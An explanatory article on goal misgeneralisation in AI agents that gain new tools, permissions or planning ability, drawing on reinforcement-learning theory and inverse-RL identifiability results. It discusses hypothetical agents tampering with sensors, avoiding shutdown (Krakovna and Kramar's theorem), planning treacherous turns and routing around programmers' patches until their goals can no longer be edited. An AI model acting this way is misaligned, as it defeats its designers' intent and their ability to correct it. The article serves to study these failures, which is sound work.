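# Goal misgeneralisation when an AI agent gains new options

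## How a goal can fit every available action and still be wrong

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained machine learning system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. The name comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues had earlier called the problem "objective robustness failure". They adopted the new name in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they published what they describe as the first demonstrations of it in trained agents.

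The problem especially affects AI agents, systems that act on their surroundings, because developers usually change what an agent can do after training. They connect it to new software, grant it permissions, let it run for longer, or swap in a more capable model. An agent may have behaved well before such a change only because none of the actions then available to it would have revealed a wrong goal.

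### Basic terms

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. Its *action set* is everything it can do in that situation. The designers choose a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each action. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as π: S → Δ(A), a map from the set of states S to probability distributions over the action set A. They rate a policy by its value J(π), which is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

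The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. The *learned goal* is the goal that best explains what the trained agent does, including in new situations. It describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues don't require the agent to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents have such stable goals outside the situations they trained in. They took agents that had learned to reach particular coloured shapes in a maze, put each one in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Using a single score per object, they could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training required such consistency. The mazes and networks were small and simple, but at least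 for such agents, identifying a learned goal helps predict behaviour.

A *proxy* is a measure or goal that correlates with the intended one in some situations. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot whose methods for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. An *option* is a course of action that the agent can both think of and carry out, and *option expansion* is any change that gives it options it lacked in training. Option expansion is one of several sources of distributional shift, and an agent can also go wrong in a new building where its options are the same as before.

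### A robot with two actions

Suppose a cleaning robot can either vacuum or wait. Its designers want a clean floor for little effort. A clean floor is worth 10 points and the effort of vacuuming subtracts 3, so vacuuming scores 7. Waiting takes no effort but leaves the dust where it is, so it scores 0. After each round, a person inspects the floor and gives the robot exactly these rewards.

The robot also has a dust sensor. Throughout training, it reads zero whenever the floor is clean and at no other time. Training could therefore leave the robot with a different goal, to get a zero reading with little effort. If a zero reading is worth 10, vacuuming still scores 7 and waiting still scores 0.

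Now the designers give the robot an arm, which lets it cover the sensor with tape at an effort of 1. The sensor then reads zero while the floor stays dirty.

| Action | Intended goal: clean floor, less effort | Learned goal: sensor at zero, less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor (new) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Covering the sensor is the worst of the three actions under the intended goal but the best under the learned one. The inspector still gave the right rewards, 7 for vacuuming and 0 for waiting. More training of the same kind would not have helped, because a robot with the sensor goal vacuums every time and collects the full reward, so the inspector has nothing to correct.

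Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite order: J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). With only vacuuming and waiting in the set, the robot's two goals give the same ranking. Adding covering makes the pair hackable without changing either goal, because vacuuming scores 7 and covering −1 under the intended goal, while vacuuming scores 7 and covering 9 under the learned goal.

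Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, distinguish situations in a similar way. They call a situation "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and point out that training in such situations never provides a signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. In their setting the actions stay fixed and the layout of the environment varies, whereas the robot's room stays the same and becomes a distinguishing situation once the robot has an arm and some tape.

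The example shows that correct feedback could not rule out the sensor goal, but not that training would produce it. Which goal the robot learns depends on the biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be favoured when they rest on simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent signals, and a sensor reading plausibly does both. A new option does harm only if it scores higher than the old ones on the learned goal. If covering the sensor had subtracted 4 points instead of 1, it would have scored 6 on that goal, and the robot would have kept vacuuming with no visible sign that its goal was wrong.

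### Four ways to gain options

The simplest way for an agent to gain options is to get new tools or permissions. The robot gets an arm, or a software agent gets a password, an email account or the right to make payments. These add to the list of actions the agent can take. Someone has to grant them, and can at least ask what the agent might do with them.

An agent's control can also become finer or last longer while its list of actions stays the same. A robot that could always move its brush, but only clumsily, may become precise enough to sweep dust just past the edge of the sensor's view. Shah and colleagues trained an agent for episodes of 25 steps in a game where it earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Monsters were nearly always present during those steps, so picking up shields made sense. When the episodes ran to 200 steps, with the same actions available,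 the agent often outlived the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

Sometimes the agent could always attempt an action, but something in its environment stopped it from working, such as a locked cupboard, a spending limit or a filter on outgoing messages. Removing the barrier creates an option without changing the agent. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a video game whose training levels had always ended at a wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

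The last way an agent can gain options is by getting better at finding plans, which requires no change in the world. The arm and the tape were there from the start, but the robot only now works out how it could use them on the sensor. This is why the definition of an option includes being able to think of it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical programming system that has learned to want people to click "merge" on its proposed changes to software. Writing useful code is the best way it knows to get those clicks, until it understands enough about the world to consider hacking and bribery. They call the story quite implausible as written, but it illustrates the mechanism. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, covers both routes when it describes the choice widening as an AI "becomes smarter or gains more material options". The difference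 matters for monitoring, because a review of permissions will catch the password and may catch the lifted spending limit, but it won't show that the agent has become better at planning.

### The agent must be able to evaluate the new action

When two goals rank a new action differently, the difference does not affect the agent's behaviour unless the agent can evaluate that action.

The danger arises when an agent evaluates a new action by the goal it already has, before anyone has given it feedback on that action. A robot whose policy is a fixed table with two lines (vacuum if the floor is dusty, wait if it is clean) does not do this. Giving it an arm adds no line to the table, so the robot has no disposition towards covering the sensor. Much the same is true of a neural network with one output per action. An engineer who adds a third output must choose its starting weights, and until training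 resumes those weights reflect that choice and no learned goal. If training resumes with the inspector still at work, covering the sensor earns −1 and the robot learns not to do it.

Many standard methods do not produce such agents. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) observe that methods for learning policies often assume the set of actions is known in advance and never changes. Planners are different, and in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, as an example. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead with a learned transition model, and adds up the rewards that a learned reward model assigns to the predicted results. If the cleaning robot were built this way, with a reward model that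 based its rewards on the sensor, covering the sensor would get its score of 9 as soon as the transition model could predict what tape does.

A system can meet the precondition without an explicit planner. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy, written π(a | s, 𝒜), that takes the available action set 𝒜 as an input, together with a video or other record of what each action does, so that it can choose among actions absent from training. A language model can get the same information from a written description of a new tool, and can reason in words about what the tool would achieve. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far networks without a built-in planner plan internally, though they cite evidence that the necessary parts can arise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds the general idea into its definition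 of an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The two-line table on its own would not adapt in this way.

An agent's ability to evaluate actions can fail to carry over to new ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that planning agents that propose their own targets must understand whether and how they can reach a target in order to judge it. A robot that doesn't know what tape does will not cover its sensor on purpose. Ngo and colleagues argue that a better transition model usually makes a planner more reliable in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the planner better at pursuing the wrong thing.

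### Telling goal misgeneralisation from its neighbours

In words, the definition by Langosco and colleagues is that an agent in a new environment gets low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward R′ ≠ R, where R is the reward it trained on. To put "appears to optimise" into symbols, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One explanation is an *agent* pursuing some reward function, and the other is a *device*, a fixed policy d that pursues nothing in particular:

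p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

η_agt and η_dev are prior weights over possible reward functions and possible devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the trajectories it produces there, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then ranks the goals the policy might be pursuing: η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

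Langosco and colleagues could compute these sums in a small grid world. There, a policy that walked reliably to the place where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when it started from a new square had a probability of 0.07. They concede that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so the definition is more useful for specifying what the term means than for diagnosing a real system.

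The policy that got stuck is an example of *capability misgeneralisation*, which is incompetent behaviour in a new situation. So is a robot that knocks over a lamp while swinging its new arm about. Shah and colleagues separate goal misgeneralisation from such cases more precisely by requiring that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. The taped-over robot meets this requirement because it can vacuum as well as before. The distinction is less clear outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal may often make a system fail at its task too, and describes this as somewhat reassuring because developers are unlikely to deploy a system that visibly fails.

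*Reward misspecification* can produce the same behaviour from a different fault. The cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues closes its eyes because its designers reward it for not seeing any mess, so the feedback itself is wrong and closing its eyes earns full reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the bad behaviour scores well on the training reward, as it does under misspecification, or badly, as it does under goal misgeneralisation. Covering the sensor would earn −1 from the inspector, so the robot with the tape is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and rewriting its reward function would not fix it. This test works only if the reward function has a value for the new action. If the designers had specified only 7 for vacuuming and 0 for waiting, the reward for covering the sensor would be undefined, and there would be no way to choose between the two diagnoses.

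In real cases, too, it can be unclear whether the feedback was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal from good feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to give informative answers to any question, because few of its training questions were harmful. But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations. Both faults can also be present at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

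In a *treacherous turn*, an agent behaves well on purpose while it plans to act differently once it can. This requires much more understanding than the robot has. The robot vacuumed in training because that was the best way it had of getting the sensor to zero. It didn't need to know that it had designers, what they wanted or what they would do if they discovered its goal. The difference matters for testing because the robot, given an arm and a roll of tape in a test room, will cover the sensor even while people watch, whereas an agent planning a treacherous turn would recognise the test and vacuum the floor.

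## What behaviour under limited actions reveals about a goal

Watching the cleaning robot before it gets its arm shows only that it prefers vacuuming to waiting. There are six ways to rank vacuuming, waiting and covering the sensor, and the robot's choice rules out the three that put waiting above vacuuming. One of the remaining three puts covering the sensor first, and watching for longer would not rule it out.

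Researchers study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved an early theorem about it, which Amin and Singh (2016) restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

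(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each of d states. P_π and P_a are tables giving the probability of moving from any state to any other, under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total reward from each state onwards, so the inequality means that the policy's action leads somewhere at least as good as a does.

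With d states and k actions, there are at most d(k − 1) informative inequalities, because comparing the chosen action with itself gives only 0 ≥ 0. A robot with two actions therefore gives at most one informative inequality per state. However many inequalities there are, they never single out one reward function. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good.

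### Differences that can never affect behaviour

Some of the goals left standing differ from the intended one only on paper. An agent that counts its rewards in cents acts just like one that counts in dollars, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what else a designer can add to a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Their answer was *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and gives the agent an extra reward F whenever it moves from s to a next state s′:

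F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This term shifts the total reward of every plan from s₀ by the same amount, so the best plan does not change.

Other bonuses can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 points at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. One move forward and one back then earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent does best by repeating this forever. Experimenters in 1998 saw an agent learn to drive a bicycle in circles around its starting point for this reason. A potential-based bonus would take away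 the 3 points on the move back, so the loop would lose 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal for the original reward. The guarantee has to hold for every original reward function and every *transition function*, the rule τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that shaping is the only safe addition if one may choose the transition function freely. In a single fixed environment, many other differences in reward can have no effect on the agent's behaviour.

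In a task that lasts one round, shaping changes the score of every action by the same amount. Switching from the clean-floor goal to the sensor goal adds 10 to covering the sensor and nothing to vacuuming or waiting, so shaping cannot account for the difference between the robot's two goals. The two goals must therefore lead to different behaviour under some transition function, and giving the robot an arm produces such a function.

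### A missing action as a change in the environment

Gaining a new tool can be described equally well as adding an action or, as in the theorem, as keeping the actions fixed and changing what they do. Suppose "cover the sensor" was on the robot's list of commands from the start. Without an arm, the command has the same result as waiting, because the floor stays dusty and the sensor detects dust. Adding the arm changes the result of the command, so that the sensor reads zero while the floor stays dusty. In the inequality above, P_cover was equal to P_wait throughout training, so comparing vacuuming with covering only repeated the comparison between vacuuming and waiting.

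Amin and Singh change what an agent's actions do, both to limit its options and to give it new ones. When their method needs only two actions and the agent has more, they make each extra action equivalent to one of the two. They also treat the walls of a maze as part of the transition function, since a wall changes where a move leads. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit every move. After the experimenter rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which fits only the second explanation.

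This translation directly covers new tools and lifted barriers. An agent that gets better at planning is a slightly different case, because only its model of the transition function has changed. But the observer still has no record of how the agent acts when it knows what tape can do.

### What carries over to a new environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. Suppose an observer sees an optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Another reward function R₂ fits equally well if there is some number Ψ(s) for each state such that, averaging over the next state S′,

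E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. To build such a function, one can pick any values Ψ at all, set the rewards so that the optimal actions exactly achieve them, and let every other action fall short by any amount. The robot's vacuuming could be worth 7 points or 7,000, and waiting anything less.

This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because an optimal agent acts the same way under all of these reward functions. It becomes a problem when the transition function changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for A and 0 for B then has the same average, 5, as a reward of 0 for A and 10 for B, so training on the averages cannot distinguish the two. If A later becomes nine times as likely as B, the averages become 9 and 1. For a transition that never occurs in training,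 such as from a dusty floor to a taped sensor, the reward could be anything.

Skalse and colleagues generalise this result. For any true reward function R₁, training environment τ₁, new environment τ₂ and table of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward function R₂ that gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ in training. In the new environment, R₂ gives the expected reward L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ. For example, whether the table entry for covering the sensor is 9, −1 or a million, some reward function that fits the robot's training gives covering the sensor that expected reward in the new environment.

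Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the guarantee fails if the transition function differs in even one state. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and find that two functions compatible with the observed behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, which is relevant to an agent that starts to give more weight to the distant future. The reason is visible in the shaping formula. An addition that is invisible at discount factor γ₁ splits, at γ₂, into two parts:

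γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracket is still harmless, but the last term is a real reward for entering s′. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and some state has a potential of −1,000, entering that state now earns an extra 90 points. No behaviour at the old discount factor could have revealed this. A smaller change in γ gives no protection, because potentials can be arbitrarily large.

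These theorems show that some reward function compatible with training goes wrong, but they do not show whether training is likely to find it. The strongest theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. With simpler rewards, value can no longer be shifted between outcomes in this way. However, they point out that there are still no guarantees when the agent can reach very different states in the new environment. In such states, for example a room with a taped sensor, what a learned reward function does depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

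An observer who can vary the environment can learn much more about an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh show that when rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment only if they are equal up to positive scaling and an added constant. An experimenter with complete control over transitions can recover the reward function except for that scale and constant. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates for its favourite state with each experiment, and does the same for its least favourite. The experimenter then finds the value of each remaining state by offering a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

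Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points, on average, at the square where it was least accurate. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching two experts with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments identifies that function up to a constant.

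For the robot, this means giving it an arm in a test room and watching what it does. The approach fails for options that nobody has thought of or can yet create, and for an agent that plans a treacherous turn.

### A theorem about shutdown

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to establish what is likely, not just what is possible. They ask whether an agent in a new situation will choose to shut down.

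Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every assignment of rewards to states that makes the trained agent's action best in each visited state. In CoinRun, the video game from the previous section, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one goal from this set at random, each equally likely.

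The next step is to swap the rewards of two states that the agent never visited in training. Its training behaviour should still be optimal after the swap, so the altered goal also belongs to the set of goals consistent with that behaviour. Goals can then be grouped into families whose members contain the same reward values in a different order.

Now the agent finds itself in an unfamiliar state. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, where it collects a reward once and nothing afterwards. All other actions keep it running. Among the states it can reach there may be *recurrent* ones, to which it can return again and again. Rewards are never negative. If r_term is the reward for shutdown and r_rec the reward for a recurrent state, the agent compares

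γ · r_term  with  γ · r_rec · V

where V is the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent can reach the state in one step and stay there, then V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The argument requires only that V exceeds 1. At γ = 0.9, this is true of any state where the agent can stay forever and which is at most 22 steps away.

Suppose shutdown is the best choice under some goal. Since V is greater than 1, r_term must be larger than r_rec. Swapping the two rewards gives the larger one to the recurrent state, which the agent can visit repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal under which shutdown is best can be turned into n goals under which carrying on is best. No two shutdown goals produce the same new goal, because each swap moves the high reward to a different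 place. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each family therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n = 9.

Shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is the highest of n + 1 numbers. If those numbers are in random order, the chance of that is 1 in n + 1.

The fraction is a lower bound, and the same assumptions can produce much more extreme figures. Suppose the agent can reach any of nine states in one step and stay there forever, and all rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the highest reward among the nine states, which happens for one goal in ten billion. Nobody should believe such a figure about a real machine, and its size is a reason to examine the assumptions behind it closely.

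Shutdown in this setting is an action the agent could take itself, so "avoiding shutdown" doesn't require resisting anyone. For example, a robot that keeps vacuuming when it could have switched itself off has avoided shutdown in the theorem's sense.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions at the end of their paper, and their definitions contain several more. The table includes all of these, plus one condition that they do not state.

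| Assumption | How well it fits real systems |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal that works like a reward function | Doubtful for large networks, and a point of dispute |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set | The most doubtful, because training methods favour some solutions |
| The agent acts optimally for its goal in the new state | Doubtful, since skills may not carry over |
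| Each state has its own reward, and swapped rewards are equally plausible | Doubtful, since learned goals probably depend on features that many states share |
| States and actions are finite in number | A harmless simplification in most cases |
| Rewards are never negative | Doubtful, since many tasks subtract points for each step |
| The discount factor is high enough | Usually mild, as the 22-step example suggests |
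| Shutdown is certain and final, and never occurred in training | Plausible for some agents, false where training included shutdown |
| The agent cannot get back to any training state from the new one | Doubtful, since most new tools leave familiar situations within reach |
| No untried action led from a training state to an unvisited one (unstated) | True if the new options were really blocked, false if the agent merely never tried them |

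The swapping step relies on the unstated condition that the new option was physically impossible during training. Suppose instead that the robot could always have entered a cupboard but never did, because under its goal the cupboard is worth 0 and vacuuming 7. If we swap the cupboard's reward with that of another unvisited state worth 50, the robot should have entered the cupboard during training, so the altered goal no longer fits its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues make the corresponding point in their own setting, where rewards outside the visited states can take almost any value, but the rewards for moves that lead out may have to "compensate" so that leaving does not become attractive. An option that was physically impossible in training avoids this problem, so the theorem fits option expansion better than it fits an agent that has not explored much.

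Negative rewards cause a different problem. If every further step subtracts a point, shutting down stops the losses, and a higher V makes staying on worse. Adding a constant to make every reward positive doesn't fix this, because the agent collects the constant once if it shuts down and many times if it stays on.

Satisfying the assumption that the agent never returns to a training state can make the random draw harder to believe. One could count "dusty room, robot with arm" as a different state from "dusty room, robot without arm", so that every state after the upgrade is new. But then the random draw would give the robot with an arm a value for clean floors that is unrelated to the value it had the day before. This would be strange in a trained network, which will usually treat similar inputs similarly.

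### Counting new options for the robot

A simpler calculation shows why the number of new options might matter. Suppose the robot's learned goal gives vacuuming 7 points, as before, and that, as far as we know, the value it gives a new option is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10. The new option has a 15% chance of beating vacuuming, because values between 7 and 10 cover 3 points of the 20-point range. If the robot gains ten new options whose values are independent, the chance that at least one beats vacuuming is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. With twenty, it is 96%.

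These percentages measure the chance that the robot changes its habit, which is not necessarily harmful. The new option might be a mop, which the designers would also prefer to the vacuum cleaner. The change is harmful only if the robot's preferred option is worse than vacuuming under the intended goal, and the calculation contains no information about that.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the possible values run from −5 to 5, no new option ever beats vacuuming, and if they run from −100 to 100, a single new option has a 46.5% chance of doing so. The result depends just as much on the values being independent. If the ten options are all ways of covering the same sensor and have the same value, the chance that any of them beats vacuuming is still 15%, and adding more such options doesn't change it. The number of new options is therefore a poor guide to risk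 unless they differ in ways that matter to the learned goal.

The probability that the robot ranks covering the sensor first also depends on whether we count rankings or values. Three rankings were consistent with the robot's behaviour at the start of this section, and one of them put covering the sensor first. Treating those rankings as equally likely gives a probability of one third, while treating values from −10 to 10 as equally likely gives 15%, and nothing about the robot gives us a reason to prefer either method.

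### The objection that training does not pick at random

Arguments of this form are common in writing about AI risk. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes them as reasoning that, because some space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to an argument in a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. According to that argument, very many goals could motivate a schemer, but only a few specific goals would make a model behave well for honest reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer.

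Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In their example, a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that fits the 992 examples can give any answer to the rest, so almost all such functions are useless on new sums. Judging by the number of functions, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but networks trained on this task do generalise to new sums.

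Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for networks that did well on training data and badly on new data. They found many, close to the networks that ordinary training produces, so bad solutions are available to training. The bad networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced networks that scored 98.5%. Training evidently favours some solutions very strongly, so counting all solutions equally is misleading.

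They trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as the robot's two probabilities illustrate. The random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem applies this principle to goals. Without the principle, n/(n + 1) is still a proportion of goals but no longer a probability.

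In reviews posted with the essay, one commenter replies to the objection by arguing that the overfitting comparison fails because it counts functions when it should count networks. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same simple function, and few produce any given complicated one, so a count over weights would predict good generalisation. On this view, counting and simplicity arguments are versions of the same argument, and one can still ask what share of weight settings produces goals that people would want.

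Another commenter doubts that counting possible goals then adds anything. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, most guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 0.6 is very likely to be nearly right. Once some possibilities have much more weight than others, the weights determine which conclusion is likely. A defender answers that unwanted goals get more total weight under every reasonable weighting he can think of. The sceptic asks why the same reasoning would not rule out image classifiers, or language models that follow instructions in languages their instruction training did not cover. The sceptic also cites CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in a few percent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin, although many stranger goals would have fitted those levels too.

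The objection is a valid criticism of the percentages, because nobody has derived a weighting from how networks actually learn and used it to count goals. Neither the 90% nor the 80% is therefore an estimate for a real system. The objection is a much weaker reason to expect the intended goal. The addition network had to solve more problems of the same kind, and the matching test for the robot would be more dusty floors. A robot with the sensor goal passes that test perfectly without having memorised anything, and it generalises as well as one whose goal is clean floors. Evidence that networks find simple, general solutions doesn't show which of two simple, general goals a network will learn, and a bias towards simplicity may even favour the sensor goal.

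Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a precise inner goal separate from its behaviour. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarising patterns in what it does. On their view, training only has to produce systems that behave correctly "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". This fits the behavioural definition of a learned goal that Shah and colleagues use, and it undermines the first assumption in the table. But giving a system new options changes which scenarios it encounters, and Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which patterns of behaviour become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

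Their estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less does not apply to goal misgeneralisation, which requires no deception. One of their own examples shows the difference. They imagine a hospital system that generates many possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that generating more plans would lead the system to find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never perform the surgery, but would not make it hack its server or blackmail the management.

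## Why choosing from more options can produce worse outcomes

The hospital system that Belrose and Pope imagined gets worse as it generates more plans, even though the classifier that scores them stays the same. Arbital's *Context disaster* presents a general argument about this pattern by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, under the name "more options, more problems". When an agent gains options, the one that best satisfies its goal can change from a good one to a harmful one.

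The entry's example is an AI whose programmers train it to produce smiles. At first, its abilities are so limited that it can only make people smile by doing its work well. Its goal stays the same, but it later becomes able to tickle people, give them heroin, or fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The argument is about how the option that best satisfies one slightly wrong goal can change as the AI gains more options. Unlike the counting arguments in the last section, it involves no claim about what share of possible goals is bad.

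### The argument as three inequalities

Let V be what people truly value, on a scale where 0 is the value of never running the AI. U is the goal the AI actually pursues. Π₁ is the set of policies that the AI can understand and devise at an early time t, and Π₂ is the wider set it has at a later time u. Call π₁* the policy in Π₁ that the AI expects at time t to score highest on U, and π₂* the policy in Π₂ that it expects at time u to score highest. E means an expected value. Its subscripts show whose beliefs it uses, Q for the programmers and P for the AI, and at what time. "More options, more problems" then occurs when

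E_Q,t[V | π₁*] > 0

E_P,t[V | π₁*] > 0

E_P,u[V | π₂*] < 0

At first, the programmers expect the AI's favourite policy to do good, and the AI's own predictions imply that it will. Once the AI has more options, its predictions imply that its new favourite policy will leave people worse off than if they had never switched the AI on. The inequalities apply V to the outcomes the AI predicts, so the AI doesn't need to know or care about V.

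The cleaning robot fits all three lines, because the action it ranks highest is worth 7 to the designers before it gets its arm and −1 afterwards.

A threshold of 0 makes this definition demanding. If the arm had only reduced the robot's value from 7 to 2, the designers would have lost most of the benefit, but the robot would still have been better than no robot. Much of the evidence for the argument supports this milder loss.

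For a treacherous turn, only the middle line changes, from > 0 to < 0. The programmers still expect the early policy to go well, but the AI already expects it to end badly for them. This makes sense only if a policy also covers the future, for example "behave well until nobody can interfere, then stop". The entry therefore gives a finer version in which the AI expects V to be positive up to time u but negative over all time. Neither version mentions an intention to deceive. That is a further assumption, because an AI that merely knew more than its programmers about the side effects of its work could satisfy the changed line without hiding anything.

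### Fitted rules and patched rules

The inequalities define a failure but do not explain why it should be expected. Several mechanisms could produce one, and the simplest is that learning fits a goal to the options that came up early. Every goal in the training-compatible goal set does well on those options, however it scores the rest. This alone makes the highest-scoring option in the wider set unpredictable, but not necessarily bad. To expect a bad choice, we also need a reason why the learned goal would so often be wrong about the option it scores highest.

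Patching an AI's goal is one reason more options can produce worse outcomes. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that pursues human happiness and starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans research into a new one. Further patches lead it to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, to pay people to do it, and to plan an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and all seems well until it finds a way to make brains produce their own opiates, by which time the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

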